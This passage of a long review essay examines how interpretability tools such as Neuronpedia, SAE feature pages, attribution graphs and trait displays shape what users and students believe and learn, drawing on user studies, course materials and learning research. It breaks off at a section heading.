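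Older image models also provide evidence against using neurons as units of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons explain AlexNet less well than principal components, which are directions that combine many neurons. This may be due to AlexNet's design, since Cammarata attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's neurons to its architecture.

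### Which texts did they use?

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters asks what texts Goodfire used. Researchers want to understand models partly to anticipate harmful behavior in new situations, so an explanation that works on familiar text may not help when it matters most. The blogger suggests testing neurons on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model can learn only from the prompt.

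Without a test, this objection doesn't show that neurons become messy on such texts, but the choice of dataset has misled researchers before. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. If every text in a sample that mentions boats is about the *Titanic*, a neuron that responds to boats will look like one that responds to the *Titanic*.

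### Browsing neurons and groups of neurons

Learners can now look at the evidence themselves. Goodfire's paper comes with a neuron atlas, Cammarata's essay links to a browsable version of the retrained image model, and Neuronpedia has its own collection of millions of neurons. Neurons are also simpler to identify than features, because neuron 2760 in layer 28 of a given model is the same unit for everyone, with no dictionary to specify.

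But many neurons work in groups, which learners can miss by looking at them one at a time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for these groups in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the neurons with the most influence on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, divided the resulting network into "communities", and tested the communities on new prompts. Goodfire has put the full collection online in an interactive explorer.

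One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial". The researchers tested the community on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same.

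| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four that rank among the most important on over 20% of prompts | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers account for almost all of the MLP contribution that matters here. Yet removing any one of the six has almost no effect, because the others compensate. A student who switches off one neuron and sees the same answer shouldn't conclude that the neuron does nothing.

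Most predictions don't have such a neat explanation yet. Communities of up to 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and for at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3%. The test texts were half educational web pages, a quarter Wikipedia and a quarter mathematics, and the figures could differ for chat conversations. Shilov and colleagues say their method may have missed some communities, and that other predictions may depend on too many neurons for any small community to explain.

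## How do the interfaces change what people believe?

Researchers have tested features and neurons far more often than the people who look at them. The closest experiments are two MIT Media Lab studies in which ordinary users saw scores computed from a chatbot's activations. In one, the display raised trust slightly but didn't change what people did. In the other, it made their judgments of the chatbot more accurate by the researchers' measure. Neither study tested SAE features or feature pages.

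### Showing users a chatbot's traits

Each score is for a trait that the researchers chose in advance. For empathy, they had the model answer the same questions with instructions to be empathetic and with instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction **v** for empathy. In the later study, the score for an activation **a** was

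s = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

If **v** is (3, 4) and **a** is (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4) / 25 = 0.4. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, using the most extreme values they could produce in simulated conversations.

A trait score is easier to check than an SAE feature because its makers know in advance what it should respond to. The researchers had Claude write instructions that called for different amounts of each trait, then compared those amounts with the scores. In the later study, the requested amounts explained at least 90% of the variance in every score. In the earlier one, they explained 73% to 90% for five traits but only 34% for hallucination.

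In the earlier study, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a circular chart with a wedge for each of 16 traits, such as "empathetic" and "sycophantic". The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat, and could rewrite the instructions at any time.

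People who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for the others. The difference was a little under half of the typical spread between people (d = 0.46). But the chart didn't lead people to revise their instructions more often. They wrote 1.64 versions on average with it and 1.58 without it, and the finished chatbots had similar traits. People still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

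The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. The group that saw it had reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Of the seven questionnaire comparisons that involved later answers, only trust after the chat showed a significant difference. If the chart had no effect on anything, seven independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time.

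In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) then ran a larger experiment with 246 people. Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without a display. For a second chat, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and 80 to a chart that changed after every message. The last group also saw a history of the scores and a note naming the trait that had just changed most.

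Participants rated six traits from −10 to 10 before and after each chat. The researchers divided the ratings by 10 and compared them with the model's scores:

error = √(⅙ Σ (rating − score)²)

The sum covers the six traits. In the first chat, the average error was 0.64 for an ordinary assistant and 0.69 for a chatbot told to be bold and willing to role-play. An error of 0.64 is like missing every trait by 6.4 points on the 20-point scale.

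In the second chat, people with either display made smaller errors than people with none (d = −0.36, where negative means less error). If the errors in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random person with a display would make a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time. People with the changing chart also made smaller errors than people with the fixed one (d = −0.32). Most of the benefit came with the role-playing chatbot, which was harder to judge.

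The displays may also have limited overconfidence. People without one became 0.41 points more confident, on a 7-point scale, that they could predict the chatbot, although they were no more accurate. People with a display showed no such increase. This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers tested the change within each group rather than the difference between the groups, and the increase was barely significant (p = 0.046).

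### Accurate about what?

The main limit of the 2026 result is that participants' answers were graded against the same scores they saw on the display. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't just copy one reading. But someone who watched the empathy score stay below zero for ten messages could give a low rating without learning anything about how the chatbot behaves.

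One participant ignored the changing chart, read the replies, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating. The internal empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. They acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The participant may have missed a real coldness in the model, or the score may measure something other than what people mean by empathy.

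People's ratings were further from the model's scores after the first ten-minute chat than before it, even though they had just seen how the chatbot behaved. This raises the question of whether the scores are accurate. The researchers had checked them against instructions written to produce certain traits, and three people had checked a sample of those instructions. A stronger test would have independent judges rate the replies in the participants' own conversations, then see whether the display moved participants' ratings closer to the judges'.

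The two studies also measured different things. In the 2025 study, participants predicted the traits only before seeing the chart, so the study couldn't show whether the chart improved their predictions. Most were already satisfied with their chatbots and had little reason to rewrite anything. In the 2026 study, the researchers told people to pay attention to the chatbot's personality, and two of the three groups saw a display while making their first ratings. Karny and colleagues suggest that a harder design task or more practice might have produced changes in 2025 too.

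In MIT Media Lab's interview *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn described the display as "something like a brain scan for AI" and concluded that transparency alone is not enough. The comparison is easy to understand, but it may lead people to expect the reliability of a medical instrument. In the 2025 chart, the hallucination score appeared as the same kind of wedge as the other scores, although it had done poorly in validation.

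Both studies used small Llama models and ten-minute chats. They suggest that people without training can use information from inside a model when researchers have named and checked it. Visitors to Neuronpedia also have to decide whether to believe the labels, and the MIT experiments don't show how well they do that.

### Technical training doesn't prevent over-trust

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use tools that explain predictions made from tables of data. Some used a model whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input. Others used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. They studied a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

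The researchers had planted faults. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants voiced suspicion about it. One saw the spike, wasn't sure why it was there, and decided it made sense because the tool showed it so clearly. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

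Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were about as likely to find the explanations reasonable and rated the model about as ready for use. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

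Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Visitors could easily think the same of Neuronpedia, which is well known in the field and hosts work from famous laboratories, but nobody has measured whether they do.

People can also mistake a feeling of understanding for real understanding, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure of how a zip works, for instance, until asked to explain it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect in 40 supervised participants and 107 crowd workers, all using SHAP-based explanations. Participants felt they understood the AI less well once the researchers had examined their understanding. High ratings for helpfulness, like those in the 2025 MIT study, are therefore poor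 evidence of understanding.

Explanations can also affect decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Those who saw an explanation for each recommendation accepted the AI's advice more often, even when it was wrong. The review also cites a survey that found results in this field are often inconsistent across measures such as trust, understanding and performance. Not every explanation increases trust, and an increase in trust is not always harmful.

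### What happens when people use SAE tools?

The few user studies of SAE tools are small, and nearly all the participants already knew something about the method. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students 30 minutes to explore SAEfarer, which displays features of a model that sorts news articles by topic. Like Neuronpedia, SAEfarer has example texts and a box for testing new ones.

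The students liked the tool but noticed that it showed only a few words around each peak. When they copied a snippet into the test box, the feature could respond differently because the rest of the article was missing. Some students found features that were active on many of the model's mistakes, but they couldn't tell from the snippets whether the model had misclassified those articles or the dataset had mislabeled them. Some also doubted the quality of the SAE.

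These students all did research on interpretability, so a failed test made them question the snippet or the SAE. A beginner might blame their own typing instead, or read the snippets without ever running a test. The study had no beginners to compare them with.

*ConceptViz* (2025) reports a study with 12 computer science students. While exploring features related to superheroes, one student found a second feature close to the first. Testing showed that this second feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. A user who relied on the features' closeness could have concluded that both were about heroes. A test box can correct such a first impression, but one case doesn't show how often users make these corrections.

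### Strongest examples first

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how convincing a list of top examples can be. They studied single numbers in the final-layer activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. They call each number a neuron, although it differs from the MLP neurons on Neuronpedia.

One of these numbers, 221, seemed to have an obvious meaning, but a different one for each source of text. The questions from the website Quora with the highest values asked what songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of pockets and bags.

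The researchers then looked at the top ten sentences for 25 of these numbers and for 33 random directions. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Set of ten sentences | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for one of BERT's numbers | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

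Top examples for a random direction looked as meaningful as those for BERT's individual neurons. The bottom row also shows the risk of browsing alone, since a single judge saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think the illusion has several causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection of text also covers only a small part of what people write, so the farthest sentences in two collections can be about quite different things. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns for each BERT neuron. The judges could also have made mistakes.

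The percentages don't apply directly to SAE features, because training pushes features to be inactive on most tokens, which isn't true of a random direction in BERT. But a feature page also takes its top texts from a limited sample, so the same problem can arise. As with the "*Titanic*" neuron, a pattern in the examples may be only part of what a unit does.

Examples can change people's opinion of an AI as well as their idea of how it works. *EUCA* (2021) describes a study by Cai and colleagues of 1,150 people who played an online game in which an AI guesses what they draw. People who saw similar drawings as an explanation felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Contrasting drawings didn't always have this effect, because they could expose the AI's limits. By analogy, a feature page that showed near misses next to the top texts might teach visitors more, even if it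 impressed them less, but nobody has tested this.

### A label above the evidence

On Neuronpedia, visitors read a feature's label before they reach the texts it is based on. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of what people do with a label. In the study, 24 AI experts received descriptions of 12 features of GPT2-Small. From the description alone, each expert wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't.

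The researchers compared labels in ordinary English with labels in a simple code. For a feature that fires on "p.m." after a time, the code specifies any time followed by exactly "p.m." The English label described a reference to time in the "p.m." format, and one expert took this to include any time in the evening and left out "p.m." Every expert who saw the code included "p.m."

Extra words in labels also misled people. One feature fires on variants of "expected to", but its English label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One expert therefore wrote a sentence about the meaning of the phrase itself as a near miss, but the feature fired strongly on it.

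Boggust and colleagues scored each expert's answers by taking the highest activation among the expert's three phrases and subtracting the activation on the near miss. The code did at least as well as English for 9 of the 12 features. English did better for a feature that fires on days of the week in full sentences. The English label mentioned specific events, and experts wrote whole phrases, while the code led many to write just "Monday", which barely activated the feature.

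The researchers had deliberately picked features with accurate labels, yet small differences in wording still changed what experts expected. Wrong labels could mislead them more. The wording also depends partly on chance. When Boggust and colleagues repeatedly labelled the same features from different samples of each feature's texts, Neuronpedia's older method produced the same label only 12% of the time and a newer one never did, compared with 34% for the code. These figures overstate the disagreement, because two English labels can mean the same thing in different words.

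It is reasonable to guess that putting the label first makes people overlook other patterns, but none of this shows that it does. One participant in the 2026 MIT study may be an example. This person used the fixed chart to guide their ratings and barely changed them after the chat. Their final ratings described the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, although the model's score had pointed strongly toward honesty on 10 of 13 turns. But the researchers chose this participant as an example of high error, and the chart showed scores rather than a label.

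A simple experiment could directly test whether the order of a feature's label and texts affects people's predictions. Half the participants would see the label before the texts and half after them, and everyone would then predict whether the feature fires on a set of new sentences. The order would matter if people who read the label first did worse on features with bad labels.

### Showcased features and hidden errors

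A menu of showcased attribution graphs can lead visitors to expect too much of the graphs they generate themselves. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that only a quarter of their own graphs gave much insight. At that rate, if the menu were a random sample, a visitor who opened ten graphs would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding them all clear.

The effect on visitors is an inference, since nobody has compared the beliefs of people who saw selected examples with those of people who saw random ones. Visitors can guard against this effect by choosing a few feature numbers at random before they open the featured pages. Even ten random pages would give them a rough idea of how typical the featured ones are.

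Interfaces also differ in whether they show what the SAE or transcoder failed to capture. Attribution graphs include error nodes, so a user can at least see where the explanation is incomplete. Feature pages and feature maps have no equivalent. Someone who has read 20 clear feature pages for one token may think they have seen everything the model represented there, although part of the activation isn't in any feature.

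Visitors might be more cautious if each page displayed the share of the activation that its SAE reconstructs. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* offers some indirect support by citing an experiment in which 72 people trusted an AI more when it displayed higher confidence scores. But those scores were about individual predictions, and readers may find it much harder to know how to use the fact that an SAE explains 80% of the variance.

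### Maps with neat clusters

Maps of features usually come from UMAP, a program that places items with similar lists of numbers close together on a flat page. UMAP distorts distances, and Yan and colleagues warn that it can also create clusters of features that aren't similar.

The choice of picture can change the apparent structure of a model. One study took features of Gemma-2-2B that matched a list of 1,448 everyday concepts and drew them in two ways. In the middle layers, the UMAP picture had two large clusters, while a method that links overlapping groups of neighbors produced several smaller ones. A student who saw only the UMAP picture might conclude that the model divides everyday things into two categories.

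Yan and colleagues measured the maps but did not study the people who look at them. Viewers plausibly take the clusters literally, especially when the clusters have colors and names, but this too is an inference.

| Design choice | What researchers have measured | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples first | People saw patterns in top examples for random directions | Visitors think SAE features are cleaner than they are |
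| Label above the evidence | The wording of a label changed which phrases experts expected to work | Reading the label first hides other patterns |
| Showcased features | Some data scientists trusted tools because they were public and popular | Visitors expect other features to be as clear |
| Hidden errors | Trust rose with an AI's displayed confidence | Showing an SAE's error would make visitors suitably cautious |
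| Maps with clusters | UMAP misplaces some features | Viewers believe the clusters are real divisions in the model |

### Google's explainer

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the Google explainer from October 2025, combines most of these design choices on one page. Hussein and colleagues begin cautiously, writing that features represent concepts the model "might use" and presenting superposition as a theory. Later, they write as though the uncertain steps had worked. They assume that "we know" which dictionary entry matches which feature, and they introduce the map by asking which features the model uses to reason.

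The illustrations are even tidier. For a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, the example concepts are Shakespeare, literature and nature. Readers learn how labelling works by clicking through what the explainer calls an "illustrative dataset", which shows how the process should go but not how often it fails. Simple examples are a sensible way to introduce a method, but readers get no difficult feature to compare them with, such as one whose top texts support two different labels.

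The explainer also calls the dictionary entries "neurons" in its section on labelling. A reader who then visits Neuronpedia could easily confuse the entries with the model's own neurons, which have separate pages there.

In the steering demonstration, the explainer attributes the difference between the original activation and the new one to the stronger "cats" feature. But the SAE's reconstruction would normally differ from the original even without steering, as it did in the earlier toy example. The explainer says training aims for an accurate reconstruction but doesn't give a figure for its accuracy. A fairer demonstration would show three replies: one from the untouched model, one with the ordinary reconstruction and one with the "cats" feature turned up. Only the difference between the last two would be due to steering.

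The map of 16,384 features adds further processing, with UMAP setting the positions, a clustering program assigning the colors, and a language model naming the clusters. Hussein and colleagues point out that many features concern programming and say that this probably reflects the training data. This caution is useful, but they don't warn readers about the distances or the names.

The main caveat, in the conclusion, is that "there is still a lot that we don't understand about SAEs". This is true, but it doesn't help readers decide which parts of the page to doubt, because it could apply equally to the labels, the reconstruction, the steering or the map. The caveat could have been more specific. One of the authors is Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind published its negative results for SAEs the same year.

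The conclusion encourages readers to change the steering strength in the live Neuronpedia demo and see what happens. Someone who turns it up until the replies stop making sense will learn more about the method's limits than from reading the caveat.

Nobody has measured what readers believe after finishing the explainer. Researchers could give some readers the existing page and others a version with a specific warning beside each demonstration, then ask both groups how often a "cats" feature would fire on new sentences about cats. The answers would show whether the warnings made readers' expectations more accurate or only lowered them.

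## What do students do with the tools, and what do they learn?

Teachers use explorers in university courses and workshops, and some people use them on their own. No published controlled study appears to have measured what people learn from Neuronpedia. The best evidence comes from trials of similar tools and from older research on learning by discovery.

### An hour of humor features

Northeastern University (2026) ran a spring course in which teams studied how language models represent concepts from fields outside computer science. Each team had a PhD student from another field, at least one graduate student in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from the university's Bau Lab. Students needed linear algebra, probability, deep learning and programming, so they knew far more than most first-time visitors to Neuronpedia.

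Northeastern University's *Week 2*, the material for a class on steering, includes an hour-long exercise about humor. For the first 20 minutes, students search Neuronpedia for features related to humor, jokes and puns. They note each feature's number, model and layer, look for a pattern in the texts that activate it most, and decide whether it is a "clean" humor feature or also fires on other things. They also look for texts that don't activate it, which they have to write and type in themselves because the feature page doesn't list any.

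The class then compares results. One student may have found a feature for the setup of a joke and another a feature for the punchline, which would show them that a dictionary needn't represent humor with just one feature.

In the next 15 minutes, each student studies one feature more closely. They check where in a sentence it fires, what else activates it, and whether earlier or later layers have similar features. Comparing layers is hard because an SAE normally covers only one layer. A feature from layer 20 has no official counterpart in layer 10, so students have to pick one by its label or top texts, and either can mislead them.

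For the last 25 minutes, students steer a model with their feature at strengths from 0.5 to 5, using prompts such as "What's a banana?" An ordinary answer wouldn't contain a joke, so any humor probably comes from the steering. Students also try a strength of −1 to see whether the replies become less funny. The banana question is a poor test of this because there is little humor to remove, so the prompt about why the chicken crossed the road is better.

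For homework, students choose their own concept and write 10 to 20 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they involve it. They make a steering vector from these pairs by subtracting averages, as the MIT researchers did to get their empathy direction. Then they find three to five related features on Neuronpedia, compare steering with those features to steering with their vector, and explain which works better. This is the most valuable part of the lesson because students test the SAE against a simpler method they have used themselves.

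Comparing a student's own vector with a feature's direction is fair only if both move the activation by the same amount. If the student's vector has length 8 and the feature's direction has length 1, a strength of 2 moves the activation by 16 units with the student's vector and 2 units with the feature's direction. The student might conclude that the feature is useless when it only needed a higher strength.

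Northeastern also advises students to try another concept if the first doesn't respond well to steering. This is sensible for choosing a research project, but it makes a success less convincing. Suppose a useless vector has a 10% chance of seeming to work on a handful of prompts. A team that tries three useless vectors then has a 27% chance of at least one apparent success, so it should retest any vector that seems to work on new prompts.

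The class tutorial tells students that they don't need to understand how SAEs are trained. This leaves more time for experiments, but students who don't learn about the training won't know why a humor feature might stay at zero on puns when a narrower feature for puns exists. The tutorial also makes a mistake in its example of superposition, where it calls the two-dimensional directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) "nearly orthogonal if sparse". The third is at 45 degrees to each of the others. If only the third concept is present, with a strength of 1, a student who measures the first with a dot product gets 0.71 instead of zero. Sparsity means that fewer of these false readings add up, but it doesn't change the angles.

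Students in another course that term, Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), studied SAEs and criticism of them on the same day, reading a paper on extracting interpretable features together with one on SAEs trained on random models. One student summarized the reading, a second presented its strengths and a third criticized it. Two weeks later the class read the study of BERT in which random directions looked meaningful. Combining these readings with the humor exercise would give students practice with the tool and specific reasons to doubt what they found.

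### Ten minutes with a graph

*An ongoing approach to interpret LLMs* (2025) is the plan for a short workshop session with five minutes on interpretability, a five-minute demonstration of Neuronpedia and ten minutes of practice. Participants open a ready-made attribution graph for a prompt about the opposite of "small" and write down the two most likely outputs and their probabilities.

The graph displays both answers at its output nodes, so participants can get everything right without looking at a feature or an edge. They could get the same answers from a list of next-token probabilities. The exercise is a reasonable way to get people to open their first graph, but it doesn't test whether they understand it.

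A harder question would fit in the same ten minutes. Participants could pick the group of features they think matters most, write down what the model will answer without it, and then suppress the group on the same page. Many would guess wrong, and the instructor could use the wrong guesses to explain what the graph leaves out.

### Four weeks alone

BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, has participants finish with a project of their own. In *Using Neuroscope to Explore LLM Interpretability*, Sims (2024) describes starting the project with a basic background in software engineering and "no idea what a transformer was". The course had encouraged participants to read less and do more, and Sims picked the easiest task on a list of 200 open problems in interpretability, which was to search for patterns in Neuroscope and see if they held up.

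Sims had four weeks for the project and was a runner-up for a prize for education and community building. Sims reports that the project's main value was personal, and hopes that other anxious engineers will realize they are capable of such work. Confidence is a benefit, since people who are too intimidated to open a neuron's page can't learn from it. But greater confidence doesn't show that someone understands neurons better. A learner who browses alone also has no one to point out that a pattern that held for five sentences might fail on the next fifty.

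Gardner-Challis, who took the same course, won the prize with a public tutorial on steering a model with an SAE. SAELens, a software library for working with SAEs, now lists the tutorial. To write it, Gardner-Challis had to get the code working and explain each step to strangers, which makes gaps in understanding harder to overlook. Two projects by people who chose their own tasks aren't enough to tell which approach teaches more, but research on learning gives some reason to favor explaining.

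### Building the graph first

ARENA, a training programme for people who want to do technical work on AI safety, takes the opposite approach to the short workshop. In exercises released in early 2026, students write their own code for attribution graphs before they use anyone else's. They calculate how much one node influences another, then write the functions that prune the graph. After that, they use the circuit-tracer library to run experiments and study groups of features.

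A student who has written the pruning function is less likely to think a mechanism is simple when a strict threshold has only made it look that way. But ARENA's material takes one or two days, and ARENA recommends that students build a transformer from scratch first.

Another ARENA exercise starts with a steering experiment that has failed, and students have to work out why. Beginners rarely get this kind of practice, because demonstrations usually feature experiments that worked.

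ARENA now suggests that more students use language models to get through the material faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. A student who has a model write the pruning function may finish with working code without learning what the exercise was meant to teach. Instructors could check students' understanding by asking them to predict how raising or lowering the pruning threshold will change the graph.

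| Exercise | What students predict | What they test | What they explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern's humor class and homework | That a feature found by searching will make replies funnier | New texts, other layers, several steering strengths | Why the feature or their own vector steers better |
| 2025 workshop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, since they only read off two outputs |
| Sims's project | That a pattern will hold up | More examples | The project, in a public article |
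| ARENA's graph exercises | How an intervention will change the model's answer | Their own code, then the intervention | How the graph's edges and pruning work |

The prediction in the humor class is easy to fudge because "funnier" is vague. Students could instead write down how many of ten replies at each strength will contain a joke, then have a classmate count the replies that do, without knowing the strength used for each.

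### Studies of similar tools

Northeastern invited students in its spring course to join a study of what they learned, but it doesn't appear to have published any results. Other researchers have studied tools that explain how a model is built or let people change its internal states, but none of these tools teaches people to interpret SAE features.

*CNN Explainer* (2020) shows how an image-recognition model turns a picture into a label. Its developers watched 16 students use it in sessions of about 50 minutes. The students' average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on everything except how easy the tool was to understand. These ratings show that students liked the tool, but the study had no control group and no test of knowledge, so it did not measure how much they learned.

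The observations are more informative than the ratings. One student predicted that a picture of a red pepper would produce high values in the model's red channel, loaded one, and saw that it did. Another uploaded a photo of a bell pepper pizza, and the model gave probabilities of 0.71 for bell pepper and 0.2 for ladybug. The student guessed that a red dot had led to the ladybug prediction, and could have tested this good hypothesis by covering the dot.

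Teachers' enthusiasm can also be misleading. In a small study of *GNN101* (2024), a browser tool about models that work on networks of connected items, seven students generally rated the tool lower than seven teaching assistants did. The feature that the assistants rated most useful received the students' lowest rating. People who already know a subject can find a display helpful because they know what to look for.

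Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested *Transformer Explainer* in a controlled trial. The tool runs GPT-2 in the browser and shows how text passes through the model to become a prediction. They randomly assigned people with little knowledge of generative AI to the tool, a blog post or a video, and gave them up to 45 minutes with it, followed by a seven-question closed-book quiz. The final sample was 90 people.

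People who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. They did significantly better than the blog and video groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). The video and tool groups felt they understood the material about equally well, but the video group scored lower. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth story can make people feel they understand something they can't later recall.

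This result warrants caution. Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for their tool and reach significance more easily than two-sided tests. They excluded 38 of the 128 participants, partly for failing questions about the material they had just used. If these exclusions removed more weak learners from the tool's group than from the blog or video groups, the tool group's average would be too high. Two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives and review the quiz had also helped develop the tool.

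Participants did comparatively poorly on quiz questions about MLP layers, the only topic in Transformer Explainer without its own interactive display. They may have learned mainly from the interactive parts, although MLPs could also just be harder to understand. Neuronpedia's neurons come from MLP layers, so even someone who has finished Transformer Explainer may need an introduction to these layers.

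### A trial with an interpretability tool

The closest evidence comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, November 2026), which introduces a browser tool that uses the logit lens to read activations as words. The tool also offers activation patching, in which the user copies an activation from one prompt into another to see whether the model's answer changes. For example, a user can drag an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, which changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

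The researchers randomly assigned people without a formal background in AI to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. After exclusions, the 32 PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 knowledge questions correctly, compared with 8.66 for the 29 Transformer Explainer users, a difference of −1.22 (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34). Judging by the interval's width, the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, but the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 or larger. Transformer Explainer may have taught more, or the two may have taught about the same amount. PatchLens is unlikely to have taught much more by this measure.

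The estimate is also fragile. When Lincroft and colleagues put back six people they had excluded, the gap shrank to −0.54. One question used the word "weights" in all its answers, which the PatchLens lesson doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap was −0.91 out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group had also started out more interested in AI. Nobody took the knowledge test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

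Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many reused a question from the lesson with new content. The lesson had a prompt about a favorite color the user claimed to have mentioned earlier, and one participant changed it to a favorite pet. Another replaced a false arithmetic statement with "Cats are made up of small mice". Both tools accept any text, so having an example of a good question probably mattered more than being allowed to experiment.

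PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort (a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8). They complained more about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about technical terms. One PatchLens user spent a long time on the drag-and-drop method and doubted that it had ever worked. A beginner may not be able to tell a patch that truly has no effect from a mistake or a broken tool.

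Lincroft and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive lessons with static versions and with no lesson. Interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. On the topic of language models, scores fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson, so the lesson can't be the only cause. Researchers who tested only one group, before and after the lesson, could have blamed the tool for the fall.

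Learning how a model works may not make people better at using one. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study in which a short lesson on a model's workings and limits didn't stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and led them to ignore correct ones more often. They also cite a two-hour workshop that did help students judge a model's answers. A teacher who wants students to use chatbots more carefully should test directly whether they do.

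### Does guidance help?

The best evidence on guidance comes from other subjects. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 164 studies. In 108 of them, some learners had to discover the material without help, while others received more explicit teaching. The unassisted learners did worse on average (d = −0.38). If scores follow a bell curve, the average unassisted learner would be at about the 35th percentile of the taught group.

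In the other 56 studies, discovery came with some form of support and did better than the alternatives (d = 0.30), though the results depended heavily on the type of support.

| Type of discovery | Compared with | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | More explicit teaching | −0.38 |
| Unassisted | Worked examples | −0.63 |
| Guided, with regular help or feedback | Other instruction | 0.50 |
| Learners explain the material | Other instruction | 0.36 |
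| Learners generate rules, images or answers | Other instruction | −0.15 |

The bottom row may be a warning for teachers who use feature pages. A student who reads the texts that most activate a feature and then writes a label for it is generating a rule. Players of the Neuronpedia game did the same, although they got a score. On this evidence, students will probably learn more if they also test the label, get feedback and explain its failures.

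Worked examples, in which the learner studies a complete solution before trying a similar problem, may be nearly as good as guided exploration. Alfieri and colleagues found almost no difference between worked examples and supported discovery (d = 0.06). A written account of how someone tested a humor feature might therefore teach as much as an hour on the site, and students could read it even if the site were down.

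Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages, and none of the studies involved SAE features. Unassisted discovery was less harmful for adults (d = −0.26) than for adolescents (d = −0.53), and less harmful in computer skills than in science. Neuronpedia's visitors may be more like the adults learning computer skills, so unguided browsing could handicap them less than the overall average suggests.

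Developers of these tools have also found that people need guidance. Some early users of Transformer Explainer didn't know where to look first. Cho and colleagues added a guided tour, which users then rated as the most helpful feature. Even the five PhD students who tried SAEfarer, all familiar with SAEs, had a tutorial and practice questions before they explored freely. Kerrigan and colleagues still concluded that users need better ways to check whether they understand a feature.

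### What can browsing teach?

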